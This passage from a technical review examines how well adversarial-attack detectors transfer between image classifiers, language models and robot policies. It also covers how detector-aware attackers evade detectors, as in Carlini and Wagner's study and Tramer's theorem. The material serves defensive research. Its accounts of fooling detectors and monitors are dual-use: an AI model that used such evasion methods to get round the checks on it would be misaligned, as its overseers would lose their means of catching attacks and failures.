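Another problem with the MobileNetV2 figure is that it came from a detector with random projections. To reuse the detector unchanged, Vashagh and Razavi-Far copied the old projections where the stage widths matched and left the others at their random starting values. None of MobileNetV2's widths match ResNet18's, so the frozen core received random mixtures of features. Random projections leave the detector with no learned ordering of inputs, so it should score somewhere near 0.5 on average against an attack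 that ignores it. The attack most likely pushed the score down to 0.141.

Excluding MobileNetV2, detectors reused unchanged average 0.378. Moving the detector from ResNet18 to ResNet34 gave 0.444, with a standard deviation of 0.134 over three seeds, which is consistent with chance.

The results don't include two tests that would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the move. One would run the reused detector on attacks that ignore it, and the other would run the original detector on its own backbone against attacks that target it. The closest substitute is the test of the fresh detectors, which scored 0.840 against the same kinds of attack. The original detector probably did about as well on its own backbone, so moving it probably did serious damage. The results for Bakker and Louizos's probes also support this, since the probes fell to chance without any attacker.

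The 0.299 result shows that an unadapted detector is useless against an attacker who targets it, but it doesn't measure how badly the features are misaligned. Reversing the detector's scores would turn 0.299 into 0.701 on these images, but this wouldn't rescue the detector, because an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

### Fitting a map between models

GraphRectify learns its interface from labelled attacks, but work on language models suggests that unlabelled data can sometimes be enough. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 ordinary sentences through two models and computed the rotation that best maps one model's features onto the other's. They applied this rotation to a probe trained on the first model. Over 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models, the simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance on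 three core tasks where the label depends only on the input, such as recognising unsafe prompts.

More flexible maps fitted the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank some directions more than others and so distorted the direction each probe needed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly recommends aligning only the features that a probe can use, and checking before deployment that the alignment data cover the inputs the probe will receive.

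This approach will probably work less well with adversarial examples, because whether an image is adversarial depends partly on the model, and transfer was worse when the label depended on the new model's behaviour. For example, when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to please the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simplest probes.

The other reason is that transferred probes were easier to evade. When an attacker could try 20 different endings for a prompt, a transferred probe's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the probe caught just 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the new model. Alpman and Altun say that retraining takes little compute and is usually preferable if the original labelled texts are still available.

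Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a few hundred shared reference examples, computed separately in each model. The 12th number refers to the 12th example in every model, so they don't need to fit a map between models. This kept at least 85% of the advantage over chance on average, but it sometimes failed completely. Transferred probes that predict whether a maths solution will turn out correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although that model's internals did contain the information, since a probe trained on them reached about 0.785.

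The closest example for adversarial images is *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The method averages the difference between a model's features for attacked and clean inputs to get a direction, then flags a new input when its features lie far enough along that direction. It was 83.1% accurate on LLaVA and 93.5% accurate on MiniGPT-4, two models that answer questions about images. Huang and colleagues also moved the direction between these models with a linear map. GraphRectify's five-way comparison doesn't include such a map, so it is unclear whether the graph is needed.

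### Comparing answers instead of features

Class probabilities can be compared across models without alignment, because "cat" has the same place in the output of every classifier trained on the same classes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses the term "prediction inconsistency" for the basic idea of measuring how much several models disagree about an input.

In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on the combined outputs of two independently trained classifiers. They joined the class probabilities from both into one list (20 numbers for CIFAR-10) and trained a standard classifier on these lists to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. With VGG16 and ResNet50 as the pair, the detector caught between 91% and 97% of attacks, depending on the attack method. Each attack targeted only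 one of the two networks. Monteiro and colleagues argued that the two networks should have clearly different structures, so that an attack on one would affect the other differently.

Han and colleagues' detector, which checks a classifier's label against a second network's confidence in that label, supports this advice. For an ordinary VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.993 with a vision transformer as the second network, 0.984 with CLIP, and 0.951 with a ResNet34 hardened by training on attacks. An ordinary ResNet34 would be a poor choice because attacks on VGG19 often make the ResNet34 confident in the same wrong label. With the vision transformer, the average AUROC was also 0.993 for a hardened VGG19, so the same rule and second network worked for two classifiers trained differently.

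### Why similar backbones did best on road scenes

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion about which models to pair. Their system compares an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around things in a road scene, with a segmentation model, which outlines the same things. A box and an outline count as consistent if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%. If there are M consistent matches, and the two models report N₁ and N₂ objects, the score works out as

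C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If the models find 10 and 8 objects in a clean image and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the object detector find 40 objects, most of which aren't there, while the segmentation model finds 12 and only 2 match, C drops to 4/52, or 0.08. The system flags an image when C falls below a threshold, and it needs no training or example attacks.

Chen and colleagues paired each of six object detectors with each of five segmentation models and attacked each of the 11 models with PGD at a limit of 16/255. All 30 pairs had an AUROC above 0.85, and most were above 0.95. The best pairs, at 0.999, were from the same architecture family (R-CNN) and had ResNet backbones.

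Similar models do well here partly because they agree more often on clean images, which leaves more room for the score to fall. Under attack, both fail, but in different ways. An attack on a Faster R-CNN object detector with a ResNet50 backbone cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100. The attack transferred to Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same type of backbone, whose accuracy fell from 19.8 to 1.5 on the same images. But the two models reported different numbers of objects that weren't there, with different labels and sizes.

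Two fooled models are less likely to produce the same output for a road scene than for image classification, because road-scene outputs can differ in many more ways. Fooled classifiers each give one label out of ten, so they can easily give the same one. Road-scene models would have to predict the same nonexistent objects in the same places, and an attack that only maximises errors does not steer them towards matching predictions.

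The advice to use similar backbones may be less general than it looks, because some of the apparent effect of similarity may come from the particular models tested. Dissimilar pairs often included Mask2Former, a transformer-based segmentation model that reports too many objects even on clean images, which lowers its agreement with any partner. The attack was also weaker on some transformer-based models. Accuracy fell to 2.8 for Mask2Former, compared with 0.01 for the segmentation models with ResNet backbones. The weaker attack left more correct objects that could still match the other model's output.

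The score also works best against attacks that disrupt the whole scene. If both models report the same 20 objects and an attack removes one pedestrian from the object detector's output, C is still 38/39, or 0.97. If the pedestrian disappears from both outputs, C is 1. Chen and colleagues tested a more local attack by driving a car towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern. The object detector failed on the sign at 25 and 20 metres while the segmentation model still found it, and the system raised an alarm. The result is encouraging but comes from a single demonstration with a prominent object.

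Comparing two models' outputs doesn't remove the threat of an attacker who targets both models. Under such an attack, the AUROC of Han and colleagues' detector fell to 0.581 on CIFAR-10, while that of Chen and colleagues' detector stayed at 0.95 even when the attacker also tried to make the two outputs agree. The second model also adds computing time, though it adds less in a car that already runs both tasks. Chen and colleagues' pair of models took up 350 MB and processed 20 frames per second.

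Chen and colleagues' rule has no trained parts, so it stays the same when one of the two models is replaced, but the threshold may need to change. Clean images score lower with some pairs of models than with others, so a threshold chosen for two ResNet-based models could flag many clean images if Mask2Former replaces one of them.

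## Do detection methods carry over from one robot policy to another?

At least one method does, if engineers refit it to each policy. Wang, Xu and Li fitted the same kind of detector separately to OpenVLA and π0, and its average AUROC was 0.95 or higher for every attack they tried on either policy. This is transfer of type (c), like Horiba and colleagues' tests of a linear probe on π0.5 and SmolVLA. Neither group ran a detector fitted to one policy on the other. The closest evidence on moving a trained detector between robot policies comes from detectors of ordinary task failure, whose performance after the move ranges from no loss to near chance.

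### Checking the camera against the joints

The method is called visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC). Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own joints. A patch in the scene changes the camera image but can't change the joint readings.

Wang, Xu and Li first examined how patches alter OpenVLA's image features. UADA, an attack by Wang, Han and colleagues, maximises the squared difference between the policy's action and the correct one. Although that objective doesn't refer to the robot's appearance, the features at the patch came to resemble those of a robot arm. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, deliberately weakens the robot's features at the arm's actual location. In both cases the features place the robot in the wrong part of the image, and VPC measures the size of that error.

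The calculation starts by finding where the robot should appear in the image. The researchers sample points on the surfaces of the manufacturer's 3D models of the wrist, palm and gripper. They use the joint readings to find each point's position in space, and the camera's calibration to find the pixel where it should appear. The policy's visual encoder divides the image into a grid of cells and produces one feature vector, or token, per cell. A cell belongs to the expected robot region if at least one point lands in it.

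The next step is to find where the features place the robot. From 1,000 clean frames per LIBERO suite, the researchers compute the mean μ_R and covariance Σ_R of the features in robot cells, and the mean μ_B and covariance Σ_B of the features everywhere else. For a new feature vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the robot features is

D_R(z) = (z − μ_R)ᵀ Σ_R⁻¹ (z − μ_R)

This measures how far z is from the average robot feature, relative to how much robot features normally vary in that direction. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared. If robot cells average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 14 is two standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 4.

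D_B(z) is the same distance for the background. The robot-likeness of cell k is the difference between the two:

rₖ = D_B(zₖ) − D_R(zₖ)

It is high when the feature fits the robot better than the background. Using D_R alone would be less reliable, because features in an encoder's deeper layers can become similar across the whole image. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

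wₖ = exp(rₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / T)

A smaller T puts more weight on the highest-scoring cells. If the features are Gaussian, the weights rank the cells by how much more likely each one is under the robot model than under the background model.

Finally, let dₖ be the distance from cell k to the nearest cell in the expected robot region. The detector's score is

D_PV = √(Σₖ wₖ dₖ²)

If all the weight lies in the expected region, the score is 0. If 10% of the weight falls on a patch eight cells away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells.

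A patch close to the arm raises the score less, so Wang, Xu and Li tested each patch in 50 positions. Even when the patch was less than three cells from the robot region, AUROC was at least 0.90 for both policies.

They also set the alarm threshold without using any attacks, by pasting patches of random noise onto clean training images and choosing a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of these images. On the test frames, this threshold gave an average detection rate of 97.8% for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. Refitting VPC to a new policy therefore requires clean frames and a calibrated camera, whereas GraphRectify requires labelled attacks computed on the new model.

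### Masking the patch

After an alarm, VPC tries to remove the patch's influence so the policy can continue. It computes the gradient of D_PV with respect to every pixel, averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image, to find the regions that contribute most to the mismatch. The real arm also strongly affects the score, so VPC excludes the cells in the expected robot region.

It then masks the remaining cells one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and recomputes the score after each. It stops when the score falls below the threshold or it has masked a set maximum number of cells. Masking a cell sets its attention weight to zero in every layer of the visual encoder, so the other cells receive no information from it. Masking doesn't change the policy's parameters.

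Each masking step needs another pass through the visual encoder, which slows the policy during an attack. Masking also hides anything useful in those cells, such as part of the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

### How the rivals carried over

Wang, Xu and Li compared VPC with five detectors that don't use the joint readings:

- Deep kNN measures how far an input's features are from the nearest clean examples.
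- Feature Squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after reducing the image's colours or smoothing it.
- ARMOR uses unusual concentrations of attention inside the encoder.
- Jedi uses local entropy, a measure of how disordered a region of the image is.
- LGS uses sharp local changes in pixel values.

For each attack and LIBERO suite, the test used 280 clean and 280 attacked frames, seven from each of 40 attempts. Three patch attacks ran on both policies: VLA-Hijack, UPA-RFAS and EDPA. UPA-RFAS disrupts image features and draws attention to the patch, while EDPA, from Xu and colleagues, pushes the features of patched images away from those of clean ones. A fourth attack inserted a realistic second robot arm into the image. Each cell below gives the average AUROC on OpenVLA and then on π0:

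| Detector | VLA-Hijack | UPA-RFAS | EDPA | Second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPC | 0.992, 0.998 | 0.999, 0.986 | 0.995, 0.998 | 0.974, 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | 0.990, 1.000 | 0.979, 0.998 | 0.994, 1.000 | 0.781, 0.713 |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.932, 0.995 | 0.923, 0.566 | 0.921, 0.711 | 0.533, 0.621 |
| ARMOR | 0.954, 0.921 | 0.853, 0.439 | 0.851, 0.513 | 0.509, 0.477 |
| Jedi | 0.953, 0.931 | 0.929, 0.971 | 0.979, 0.985 | 0.501, 0.497 |
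| LGS | 0.931, 1.000 | 0.699, 0.765 | 0.445, 0.765 | 0.502, 0.543 |

Feature Squeezing and ARMOR worked reasonably well against UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA but fell to around chance on π0. Deep kNN and Jedi did not show this drop. On π0, Deep kNN was slightly better than VPC for all three patches, so a method can work on both policies without using joint readings.

VPC's advantage is clearest on the second-arm attack, which every other detector struggled to recognise. The researchers introduced this attack themselves, and it suits VPC well because the image shows two arms while the joint readings match only one.

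VPC was also more consistent on OpenVLA. The researchers tested four more patches there, all designed for OpenVLA's action tokens. In its worst suite, Deep kNN's AUROC fell to 0.789 for one of them, while VPC's never fell below 0.976. (The Jedi and LGS figures for UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA should be treated with caution. They are identical to those for another attack, UPA, in both the average and the worst suite, which suggests a copying error.)

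Part of Feature Squeezing's drop may come from the attack rather than the detector. UPA-RFAS cut OpenVLA's task success from 68% to 0%, but π0's only from 92% to 76%. A patch that affects the policy less gives Feature Squeezing less to detect. On π0, Feature Squeezing's AUROC was 0.995 against VLA-Hijack, which did much more damage.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Feature Squeezing did badly even where the patch was harmful. On LIBERO-Spatial, UPA-RFAS cut π0's success from 95% to 53%. Feature Squeezing averaged 0.566 over the four suites and scored 0.540 in its worst, so it can't have scored above about 0.64 in any of them.

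The method did much better on image classifiers than on π0. In the original tests, *Feature Squeezing* reported detection rates of 98% on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms.

### Why a physical reference helps

The arm's true position doesn't depend on which policy controls it, so when engineers replace the policy, they can keep the robot's geometry, joint readings and camera calibration, and refit only the four statistics that describe robot and background features. The score is a distance in the image, so it means roughly the same thing for both policies.

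Detectors based on how a patch looks have no such fixed reference. Wang, Xu and Li computed separate patches for π0 and OpenVLA. The π0 patches often had irregular patterns, while the OpenVLA patches were smoother and more natural. They suggest this is why the π0 patches were easier to detect with Deep kNN.

Changing the patches along with the policy makes the test realistic, since an attacker would also adapt to the new policy. But the comparison then doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture on the detector.

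Wang, Xu and Li kept VPC's parameters fixed when they changed the lighting and background. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every attack and suite on both policies. This shows that the fitted statistics still work after such changes, which are much smaller than a change of encoder.

The physical reference also has to be correct. In tests that rotated the camera's viewpoint without updating the calibration, VPC distinguished the shifted views from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 at three degrees and about 0.95 at five. The paper presents this as a useful way to notice that someone has knocked the camera, but it also means that a loose camera mount could set off the attack alarm.

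The main limit, which the VPC paper acknowledges, is that VPC detects only attacks that disturb the robot's visual features. A patch could instead make the policy misjudge the position of a bowl and leave its view of the arm intact. The paper argues that such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, so it would be harder to reuse across tasks. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants one patch to work against many robots. But the need for task knowledge offers less protection to a factory robot that handles the same part all day, because an attacker can easily learn its task.

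*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence that uses robot geometry. It uses the arm's expected position to discount attention that the arm itself explains, then inspects what remains. Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested it only on OpenVLA, so the results don't show whether it transfers to other policies.

### Task success with VPC

Detection carried over to π0, and so did the benefit to the task. Wang, Xu and Li ran 100 closed-loop attempts per suite in each condition. These are the average task success rates over the four suites:

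| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, VPC | π0, no defence | π0, VPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

The VPC defence raised OpenVLA's average success rate under attack from 1% to 62%, including the four attacks that ran only on OpenVLA. It raised π0's average from 56% to 89%. In both cases, VPC recovered about nine-tenths of the success lost to the attacks.

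The π0 average includes two attacks that did fairly little damage. The results for VLA-Hijack and the second arm are more informative, since both attacks cut success by more than 45 percentage points. VPC recovered about 96% of the loss from VLA-Hijack and 81% of the loss from the second arm.

Average success on clean inputs did not change for either policy, even though the detector raises some false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm leads to masking some cells outside the robot region, and the policy can usually still complete the task. If every alarm stopped the robot, the same false-alarm rate would reduce task success much more.

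The researchers also tested OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, which had to pick up a yellow toy duck and place it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, but in only 5 of 20 with a patch in view and no defence. With VPC, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16.

The improvement from 5 to 16 is probably not due to chance, but 20 trials are too few to show whether 16 is worse than 19. Detecting an attack at some point in a trial is also easier than detecting it in every frame. The trials covered one task, one attack and one policy, so the evidence that VPC works on π0 comes entirely from simulation.

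### Moving a trained failure detector

Several groups have trained a detector on one policy and run it on another, a test missing from the work on patches. These detectors predict ordinary failures, such as a missed grasp, and none of the transfer tests included an attack.

The detectors use only the camera images, the policy's planned actions, or both, so they don't depend on internal features that don't correspond between models. An attacked policy also fails, so they might catch some attacks they weren't trained on. However, a patch would also alter the images that some of these detectors use.

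The results can be compared with those of detectors trained on the new policy. Balanced accuracy here averages the shares of failed attempts flagged and successful attempts passed:

| Detector | Trained on | Used on | Measure | After the move | Trained on the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | GR00T | π0.5 | AUROC, first quarter of the attempt | 0.58–0.70 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Foresight | π0.5 | ACT | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.93 |
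| Foresight | SmolVLA | ACT | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Foresight | π0.5 | SmolVLA | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Foresight | ACT | π0.5 | AUROC | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| ReAP | OpenVLA | π0 | Balanced accuracy | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| ReAP | π0 | OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy | 0.676 | 0.770 |

### Detecting failure from actions alone

The simplest of these detectors ignores the camera. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use two numbers calculated from the policy's planned actions. Many policies plan a chunk of H actions, carry out the first s, and then plan a new chunk. Consecutive chunks therefore contain two plans for the same H − s steps. The first number is the average squared difference between those plans:

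TCE = (1 / ((H − s) n)) · Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖²

Here n is the number of values in each action, and the sum runs over the steps that both chunks cover. A high value means that the policy keeps revising its plan. The second number is the overall size of the current chunk:

ACM = √(Σ ‖a‖²)

Large values often indicate oversized corrections before a failure. A small recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the elapsed time, an encoding of the instruction, and the history of both numbers. It adds about three milliseconds per chunk.

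Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, and applied it unchanged to π0.5 in simulated household tasks. Given only the first quarter of each attempt, it achieved AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.70 across six categories of task. They describe this as well above chance and as evidence of a failure signature that doesn't depend on the policy. Chance is 0.5, so "well above" fits the top of the range better than the bottom. A detector trained on π0.5 itself scored 0.70 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones, but these are averages over tasks and aren't directly comparable with the category scores.

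ACM values may be hard to compare across policies because the formula depends on how many actions a policy plans per chunk. If a new policy plans twice as many actions per chunk and each action is the same size, ACM rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%, even though the robot behaves the same way. ActProbe standardises its inputs during training, but a new policy may have a different normal range, so the old threshold may not work.

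In a separate trial, Huang and colleagues did test an old threshold on a new robot. They calibrated ActProbe in simulation and applied it to recordings of GR00T controlling a real humanoid. They counted ActProbe as correct if it flagged a failed attempt or did not flag a successful one. It was correct on 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton.

ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 attempts, while the two other detectors tested were correct in 5 and 1. But each attempt either failed or succeeded, so either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct in at least 12. The test changed the robot and moved from simulation to reality but kept the same policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It does show that a detector with a transferred threshold can do worse than a trivial rule, even when it outperforms other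 detectors.

### Predicting what the actions will do

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out certain actions. Each time the policy plans a new chunk of actions, the world model takes the recent camera frames and the planned actions and predicts features of the coming scene. A small transformer scores the sequence of predictions so far. The alarm threshold varies during an attempt, and the researchers calibrate it on successful attempts. The full calculation takes about 183 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics card.

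On a real robot arm, transfer depended strongly on which policy the detector was trained on. Foresight trained on π0.5 worked as well on ACT, a smaller transformer policy, as a detector trained on ACT itself. When Foresight was trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 shows a wider range of behaviour than ACT, including recovery from mistakes. In one task, the robot should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. ACT may miss the lion and fail, while π0.5 may pick up the banana and then return for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT might never have seen such a recovery and could mistake it for failure. If this explanation is right, a failure detector should learn from policies with varied behaviour, and similar architecture alone won't be enough for it to carry over to another policy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the explanation,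 for example by removing the recoveries from the training data.

Another Foresight result is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.64 and a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for a detector trained on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, and used on OpenVLA. These can't both come from the same scores with one fixed threshold. Every flagged failure would score higher than every successful attempt that passes, so the AUROC would be at least the detection rate multiplied by the share of successful attempts that pass. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates, and if they average 0.90, their product is at least 0.80, so the AUROC must be at least 0.80 too.

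The measures use the scores differently, which could explain the gap. AUROC uses the highest score in each attempt, while balanced accuracy uses the threshold that varies over time. Suppose a successful attempt peaks at 0.7 when the threshold is 0.8, and a failed one peaks at 0.5 when the threshold is 0.3. The alarm is right both times, but the successful attempt has the higher peak, which lowers AUROC. The researchers also chose the calibration setting with the best balanced accuracy from 15 options, which probably makes that figure somewhat optimistic.

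Alternatively, the two numbers in that row may have been swapped. An AUROC of 0.90 with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 would not be unusual, and a similar experiment with another detector, ReAP, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.676. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither figure is good evidence about transfer to OpenVLA.

### Moving the threshold as well

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of moving a complete detector between two of the policies used in the work on patches. The detector has two parts. One estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images, and the other predicts how the planned actions will change that risk. The detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The researchers trained the networks and set the thresholds on one policy, then used both on the other without further adjustment.

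Moving ReAP from OpenVLA to π0 lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.05, and the opposite move lowered it by about 0.09. The transferred detectors also did worse on a time-weighted score that gives less credit for later alarms, so that a failure caught halfway through an attempt earns half credit. On π0, they scored 0.746, compared with 0.780 for detectors trained on π0. On OpenVLA, they scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 for detectors trained on OpenVLA.

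Detection may have transferred better from OpenVLA to π0 than the other way around partly because OpenVLA failed more often. OpenVLA failed in about 46% of attempts and π0 in about 20%, so a detector trained on OpenVLA had more than twice as many failures to learn from. OpenVLA also seems harder to monitor in general. Even the detector trained on OpenVLA caught only about 61 of 75 failures and, judging by its balanced accuracy, raised false alarms in about 27% of successful attempts.

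ReAP needed no data from the new policy, but the researchers had to know in advance how many actions that policy would output at a time so they could train the detector on the same format. Before moving it from OpenVLA to π0, which plans in chunks, they joined consecutive OpenVLA actions into sequences of ten and trained the predictor on those. For the opposite move, they trained the predictor on single actions.

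## Do detection rates hold when the attacker knows about the detector?

Detection rates usually don't hold when the attacker knows about the detector. Such an attacker can look for inputs that both fool the protected model and get a low detector score, and researchers have found such inputs for most of the detectors they have tested this way. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four standard detectors for image classifiers against detector-aware attacks, and none caught more than about 2% of the attacks.

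A detection rate therefore depends on both the detector and the attacker. VPC, for instance, achieved its high detection rates on OpenVLA and π0 against patches whose designers did not account for VPC. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, by contrast, used detector-aware attacks in all of GraphRectify's final tests.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran attacks with three levels of knowledge:

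- The uninformed attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- The partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector.
- The fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers suggested, even when the attacker didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which used the inner layers of a ResNet, caught 99% of attacks made with simple, fast methods. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images.

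An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the inner-layer detector, each on half of the data, and attacked one of them. The resulting images also got past the other copy 84% of the time, or 98% when the changes to the images were somewhat larger. Attacks can transfer between detectors, as they can between classifiers.

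### Signs that turned out not to be intrinsic

Several of the ten detectors relied on a property their designers thought was typical of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property of this kind separates adversarial images from natural ones.

One detector checked images for unusual values along directions in which natural images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of a natural digit are almost always zero and typical attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, natural and adversarial images no longer differed along these directions.

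Another detector measured how typical an image's features were for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals.

Fine-grained patterns help detectors recognise attacks from unfamiliar architectures, but they may be less reliable when the attacker knows about the detector. Some attacks leave few of these patterns, and an informed attacker has good reason to choose those attacks.

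### How testing changed

The detector that held up best measured how much a network's answers varied when some of its units were randomly switched off. It detected 60% of images from the first fully informed attack. Carlini and Wagner then found that they had set up the optimisation badly, and a better version evaded the detector 98% of the time, so a detector may withstand one informed attack only because that attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, the better attack needed changes about five times larger than it would have without the detector, but they were still invisible.

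Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers test detectors against the strongest known attacks and against attackers who know the detector, use datasets beyond MNIST, release their code, and report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Others applied the same approach to defences in general. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two later studies. In one, researchers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In the other, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020.

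New detector papers now commonly include detector-aware tests, but authors usually design the attack on their own detector, so the attack's strength varies between papers.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, ignoring the computation required, detecting altered images is not much easier than labelling them correctly. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it looked easier.

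In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can either give a label or reject the input. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- For every altered image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, it either rejects x̂ or gives it the correct label of x.

The distance d can be any metric, such as the largest change to a single pixel value. According to the theorem, anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε on all but a share β of images can build a classifier that has no option to reject and is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most a share β of images.

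The classifier handles an input x̂, altered or not, in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves a clean image x, on which the detector is robust, by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct by the definition above. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an input that the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂.

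The search may find a different accepted input x′ first. But the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is within ε of the clean image, where the detector accepts only inputs that it labels correctly. The output is therefore correct, which completes the proof.

A detector robust to changes of 8/255 thus yields a classifier robust to changes of 4/255. Running this classifier by brute force is infeasible, because a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values and a limit of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. More efficient searches would still have to solve an optimisation problem that is intractable for neural networks in general.

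Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If it accepted a wrong label within ε of a clean image, the point halfway between the two would have the wrong label too, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2 on that image. The detector rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy can be much lower than the classifier's.

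### What 14 detector papers implied

The classifier is impractical, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. It needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a claim about a detector is suspect if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built.

Tramèr applied the check by adding a detector's false-alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracting the total from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% against changes of Euclidean size 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of size 2 exists, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

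The detection rates reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers better than the state of the art, most of them by a wide margin. *Feature Squeezing*, for example, implied an accuracy of 67% on ImageNet, when the best known was 54%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. The detection rates were probably too high, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

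Defences with mathematical guarantees don't show this discrepancy. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one such detector had nearly the same guaranteed accuracy, 37%, at twice that size (8/255). This almost exactly matches the factor of two in the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem ties progress on detection to progress on classification. Both may improve, so it does not prove that detection is impossible. It also does not rule out a fast detector in a case where every equally robust classifier is slow.

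The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches because patch size is not a metric. Suppose one patch-sized change on the left turns image A into image B, and another on the right turns B into C. A and C then differ in two separate places, so no single patch of that size can turn A into C. This violates the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on. Most attacks on robot policies use patches, so the theorem doesn't directly limit detectors such as VPC.

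The check also needs a false-alarm rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so Tramèr left out detectors whose papers gave only an AUROC.

For a robot, the most important limitation of Tramèr's definition is that it counts rejecting an altered input as a success. That is reasonable for a service that can decline to label a photo, but a robot arm holding a cup still has to do something after a rejection. If an attacker triggers an alarm on every frame and the robot stops each time, the detector is perfectly robust by this definition, but the task success rate is zero.

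### Training a detector on attacks against itself

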